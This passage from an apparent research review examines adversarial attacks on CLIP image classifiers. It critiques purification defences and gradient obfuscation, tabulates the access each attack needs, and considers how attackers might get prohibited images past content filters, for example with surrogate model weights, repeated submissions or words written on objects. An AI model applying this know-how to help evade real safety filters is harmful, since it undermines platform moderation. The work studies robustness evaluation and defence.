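CSR's accuracy on pixel attacks could be much lower against an attacker who knows the defence. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, it labelled 63.0% of unaltered photographs correctly and 66.3% of attacked ones. Accuracy should not rise under an attack that takes the defence into account, because the attacker could leave the photograph unchanged. Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked pictures carry information about the decision boundary, which CSR then uses. The attack moves a picture directly away from its true label, so reversing the movement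 reveals the label. This would explain why CSR does worse against attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label, which move the picture away from the true one less directly. On the colour curves, even the attack on undefended CLIP was enough to defeat CSR.

### Purification

Purification tries to remove whatever the attacker added. DiffPure does this by adding noise to the image and then denoising it. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DiffPure with a generator trained on ImageNet had 71.2% accuracy on ImageNet without an attack and 44.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255. With the decoder of DALL-E 2, a text-to-image system, these figures fell to 31.2% and 9.0%. DiffPure is also slow, taking 2.2 seconds for each small CIFAR-10 image, more than 6,000 times as long as CLIP alone.

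Random noise hides speckle far better than it hides a colour change over a large area. Noise of 127 levels per pixel averages out to about 2.5 levels over a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. If an attacker has shifted the whole patch by 25 levels, the shift is still visible, and a good denoiser will keep it as part of the picture. Enough noise to erase the shift could also erase the object.

Zhang and colleagues clean CLIP's image embedding instead of the pixels. In CLIPure-Cos, their faster version, they assume that embeddings of ordinary pictures lie close to the embedding of a caption with no object in it, "a photo of a." They then raise the cosine similarity between the image embedding and this blank caption's embedding over ten steps. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model of embeddings instead. On ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, they report 72.6% accuracy for CLIPure-Cos and 65.0% for CLIPure-Diff,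 against 0.0% for plain CLIP.

A little algebra makes the 72.6% hard to believe. Write $u$ for the image embedding, $v_0$ for the blank caption and $v_k$ for the caption of class $k$, all of length 1. The gradient of the cosine is $v_0 - (u \cdot v_0)\,u$, so every step produces a mixture of $u$ and $v_0$. After any number of steps the embedding has the form $a u + b v_0$, and the score of class $k$ is proportional to

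$$a\,(u \cdot v_k) + b\,(v_0 \cdot v_k).$$

As long as $a$ is positive, the defence only adds a bonus to each class's score, and the bonus depends on how close that class's caption is to the blank caption. If an attack gives an image of a teapot cosines of 0.26 with "teapot" and 0.27 with "vase", the defence restores the right label only if the teapot caption gets the larger bonus. That bonus would then also favour "teapot" on images of real vases.

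The high figure probably comes from a weak attack. Zhang and colleagues now state in the paper that the attacker's gradients did not pass properly through the purification, so their main results reflect gradient obfuscation. Gradient obfuscation makes an attack fail by giving it misleading gradients, though adversarial images may still be easy to find. They add that the test did not use a genuine adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind. The results therefore can't support a claim of robustness, even within the pixel budget.

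Recoloured or generated pictures would pose a further problem for CLIPure-Cos. A photograph of a green lemon may have an ordinary embedding, close to a lime's, and moving it towards "a photo of a." would not make the embedding more like a lemon's.

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing purification on unrestricted images, and DiffPure undid most of their attack's successes. However, their attack was not designed to withstand purification, and optimised colour curves would be a harder test.

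## What real adversaries need, compared with what the attacks assume

Researchers who test CLIP usually give the attacker the model's gradients, or let a search program read its probabilities hundreds or thousands of times per picture. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter may learn only whether the filter accepted it, and may get one attempt. The measured success rates therefore apply only to attackers with the access the tests assume.

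### What each attack requires

The table compares the main attacks. "Scores" are the model's probabilities for each label, and an evaluation is one run of the model on one candidate image. The evaluation counts are the limits the researchers set, and some searches stop earlier.

| Attack | Needs from the model | Evaluations | Starting photograph | Tested on a physical object | Attacker chooses the wrong label |
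|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | Label | Up to 1,000 | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Optimised colour curves | Gradients | 50 | Yes | No | In principle |
| Relighting (ITA) | Scores | Up to 4,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Coloured triangle (MSLA) | Scores | Up to 10,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrinkles | Scores | Up to 350 | Yes | No | No |
| Edited diffusion noise (ACA) | Gradients, which can come from a similar model | 10 | Yes | No | No |
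| Steered generation (AdvDiff) | Gradients | Several for each of up to five pictures | No | No | Yes |
| Searched text prompts | Label | About 160 prompts per class | No | No | No |
| Written word | Nothing | 0 | A photograph or a real object | Yes | Yes |

The number of evaluations is a poor measure of how much compute an attack needs. The triangle attack allows more than twice as many candidates as relighting, but drawing a triangle takes almost no time. Liu and colleagues need a diffusion model to render each relit candidate. Relighting one photograph takes up to 40 minutes and probably uses more compute than trying all 10,000 triangles.

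Whether the attacker sees scores or only labels matters more. The triangle, wrinkle and relighting searches all keep candidates that lower CLIP's confidence in the true label. If a filter replies only "accepted" or "rejected", the search can't tell which failed candidates came closer to succeeding. An attacker could still submit random changes. The best guide to how often these would work is the random-lamp control, which changed the label of at least a quarter of the photographs that OpenCLIP had labelled correctly.

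Attackers can do without gradients more easily than without scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a malware author who searches as a gradient-guided attack does, but picks the changes to try at random and uses their scores to keep the best.

An attacker may not need to query a deployed system that uses CLIP. Developers have published the weights of many CLIP encoders, so an attacker who guesses which one a filter uses can search for an adversarial image on a private copy and submit only the result. The attacks on LLaVA-1.5 worked this way. The attacker must still guess the filter's captions and thresholds.

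Success rates for "any wrong label" also overstate how often a picture would get past a filter. Suppose a filter blocks pictures that CLIP labels "gun" or "knife". An attack that changes the label from "gun" to "knife" counts as a success, but the filter still blocks the picture.

### The case against small-budget rules

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most research on defences assumes attackers may only make small changes to a randomly drawn photograph, a restriction real attackers don't face. The paper instead sorts attackers by what they may submit. The table lists its categories and examples, with the attacks on CLIP that fit each best.

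| What the attacker may submit | Example | Closest attack on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| A given picture with undetectable changes | None found | Small pixel changes |
| A given picture with any change that keeps its content | Illegal stream of a boxing match | Recolouring, relighting, wrinkles |
| Anything that looks like a real input | Disguise that gets past a face scanner and a guard | Generated pictures that pass as photographs |
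| Anything with the required content | Spam advertisement sent as an image | Any generated picture of the right object |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone | Patterns with no object |

Gilmer et al. (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found none. In many cases a less visible change would help, for example by delaying discovery, but attackers who couldn't manage that would use a visible change. People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping, because they want the attack to work.

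Attackers can also use methods that don't involve the model. Papers often justify studying small image changes with the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them down.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how well training a classifier to resist small pixel changes protects it against other changes. They used a classifier of handwritten digits that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed the background by any amount, leaving the strokes and their immediate surroundings alone, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test they drew a straight line across each digit at a random angle, and half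 of the digits were misclassified within six tries. A person would need to check some of those successes, since a line can make a 1 look like a 7.

The simplest attack in their paper is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures and hopes for a mistake. If a filter misses 5% of prohibited pictures, and its mistakes are independent, someone with 20 different prohibited pictures has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the platform bans users at their first blocked upload, the chance falls to 5% with the same filter, because the attacker succeeds only if the first picture gets through.

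Adversarial fine-tuning can make this attack easier, because methods such as TeCoA lower accuracy on unattacked pictures.

### The case for small budgets

Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed the small-budget contest as a deliberately simple problem, because a program can score the result without asking people. They hoped that solutions would carry over to other changes, but Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, write that this has mostly not happened. TeCoA and FARE are a partial exception, since both also resisted modest L2 changes fairly well.

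A stronger defence of the contest is that it sets a minimum. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the label may also make a small one. If both attackers have the same access and search perfectly, then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{unrestricted}} \;\le\; \text{accuracy}_{\varepsilon}.$$

Plain CLIP ViT-B/16 has 0.0% accuracy against pixel attacks at 4/255, so it is not robust to an unrestricted attacker who has its weights. A defence that withstands pixel attacks may still fail against unrestricted ones. The spectral defence CSR did well against the same kind of pixel attack but almost always failed against colour curves.

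The inequality also requires that the unrestricted attacker can make the small change. Someone who uploads an image file controls nearly every pixel, unless the platform resizes or compresses it. Someone who attacks a camera with a flashlight lacks that control, because the camera's angle, noise and exposure alter each pixel by more than the attack would. Failure at 4/255 is therefore strong evidence that a filter for uploaded files is vulnerable, but weak evidence that a camera system is.

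A minimum is useful only if researchers measure it properly. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work showed to be weaker than claimed. They recommend watching for "hardness inversion", in which a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker. An untargeted attacker, who accepts any wrong label, is stronger than a targeted one, who needs a particular label, because any image that works for the targeted attacker also works for the untargeted one. Yet CSR was more accurate against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones, which is another sign that its untargeted test was too weak.

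Goodfellow also disagrees with his co-authors about ordinary errors. He argues that an error matters more if attackers can find it easily, repeat it and use it against several models, so the overall error rate is the wrong measure of security. He suggests weighing accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attacks are likely. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy from $c_0$ to $c_1$ and raises accuracy under attack from $r_0$ to $r_1$, it pays off once the share of attacked pictures exceeds

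$$p^* = \frac{c_0 - c_1}{(c_0 - c_1) + (r_1 - r_0)}.$$

Averaged over 15 datasets, TeCoA's accuracy is 43.1% without an attack and 26.0% under PGD, while a model fine-tuned only on unattacked images scores 52.7% and 6.6%. TeCoA is therefore the better of the two only if at least 33% of all pictures carry a pixel attack. FARE is more accurate than the fine-tuned model both with and without an attack, so it is better at any share of attacked pictures. TeCoA overtakes FARE only when about two thirds of pictures are attacked. These comparisons treat all errors as equally harmful, which is wrong for a filter whose misses do more harm than its false alarms.

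### Writing a word on the object

CLIP responds to words in a picture as well as to objects, a weakness that Goh and colleagues described in 2021. Writing a word on an object, or sticking a label on it, can make CLIP name the word instead of the object. The attacker needs no gradients, scores or queries, and chooses the wrong class by writing its name.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test called ImageNet-T in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. For each ImageNet validation photograph, they picked a wrong class at random and printed its name on the image at eight random positions in the same font. They didn't optimise the word, its position or its size.

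They report an average performance drop of 34.7% for CLIP, apparently relative to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. If so, CLIP's extra loss can't be explained by the eight printed words hiding part of the object, because they hide just as much of it from an ordinary classifier. The extra loss most likely comes from CLIP reading the words.

The weakness also appears with real labels on real objects. Jia and colleagues tested fine-tuned CLIP encoders on the RTA-100 photographs, which show such objects, and the encoders mislabelled most of them. They also added misleading text to pictures in a question-answering test. SigLIP 2 stayed comparatively stable, and versions of BLIP-2 built on the language model FLAN-T5 held up better than those built on another language model. The effect of written words therefore varies with the model and the task.

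Writing a word on a sticker with a pen takes much less work than projecting a triangle, for which Zhao and colleagues had to run a search, match a colour on camera and cut out a stencil. The projection's one advantage is that it leaves nothing behind once the attacker switches it off.

Defenders can also prepare more easily for written words than for images found by searching against their model. Gilmer and colleagues note that attacks that don't depend on the defender's model produce a fixed kind of picture, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. A platform can train on its own photographs with thousands of wrong words printed on them, or run software that finds and covers text. An attacker who searches against the model can search again after every update.

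### What real attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to find fake websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

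This sample could easily miss optimised attacks. It contains pages that the detector classified with low confidence, whereas a successful adversarial example can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Such a page would pass as safe and never reach the analysts. The incident database has a similar gap, because a picture that gets past a filter unnoticed produces no report. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that proving a negative is difficult, and call for forensic methods that could recognise adversarial examples after the fact.

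The evidence about deployed systems is stronger. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. The system combines several layers into one verdict, which it doesn't return immediately. A search that needs hundreds of immediate scores would be hard to run against it, even if the model at the bottom were easy to fool.

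Human effort matters too. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

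The documented evasions of image and video systems are similarly simple. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who crop films or re-film a television screen to avoid copyright detection, and spammers who put their advertisements in images. They also collected pictures posted by people who had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. None of these cases involved optimised colours, simulated light or wrinkles, a steered diffusion model, or a filter known to use CLIP.

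The lack of cases is weak evidence about the newer methods. Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work in February 2023, before researchers had published ACA, AdvDiff, or the relighting, triangle and wrinkle attacks on CLIP. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and reports no new search. Platforms could look for such attacks by collecting pictures that their filters accepted and users later reported, and checking how many are altered copies of pictures the same filters block.
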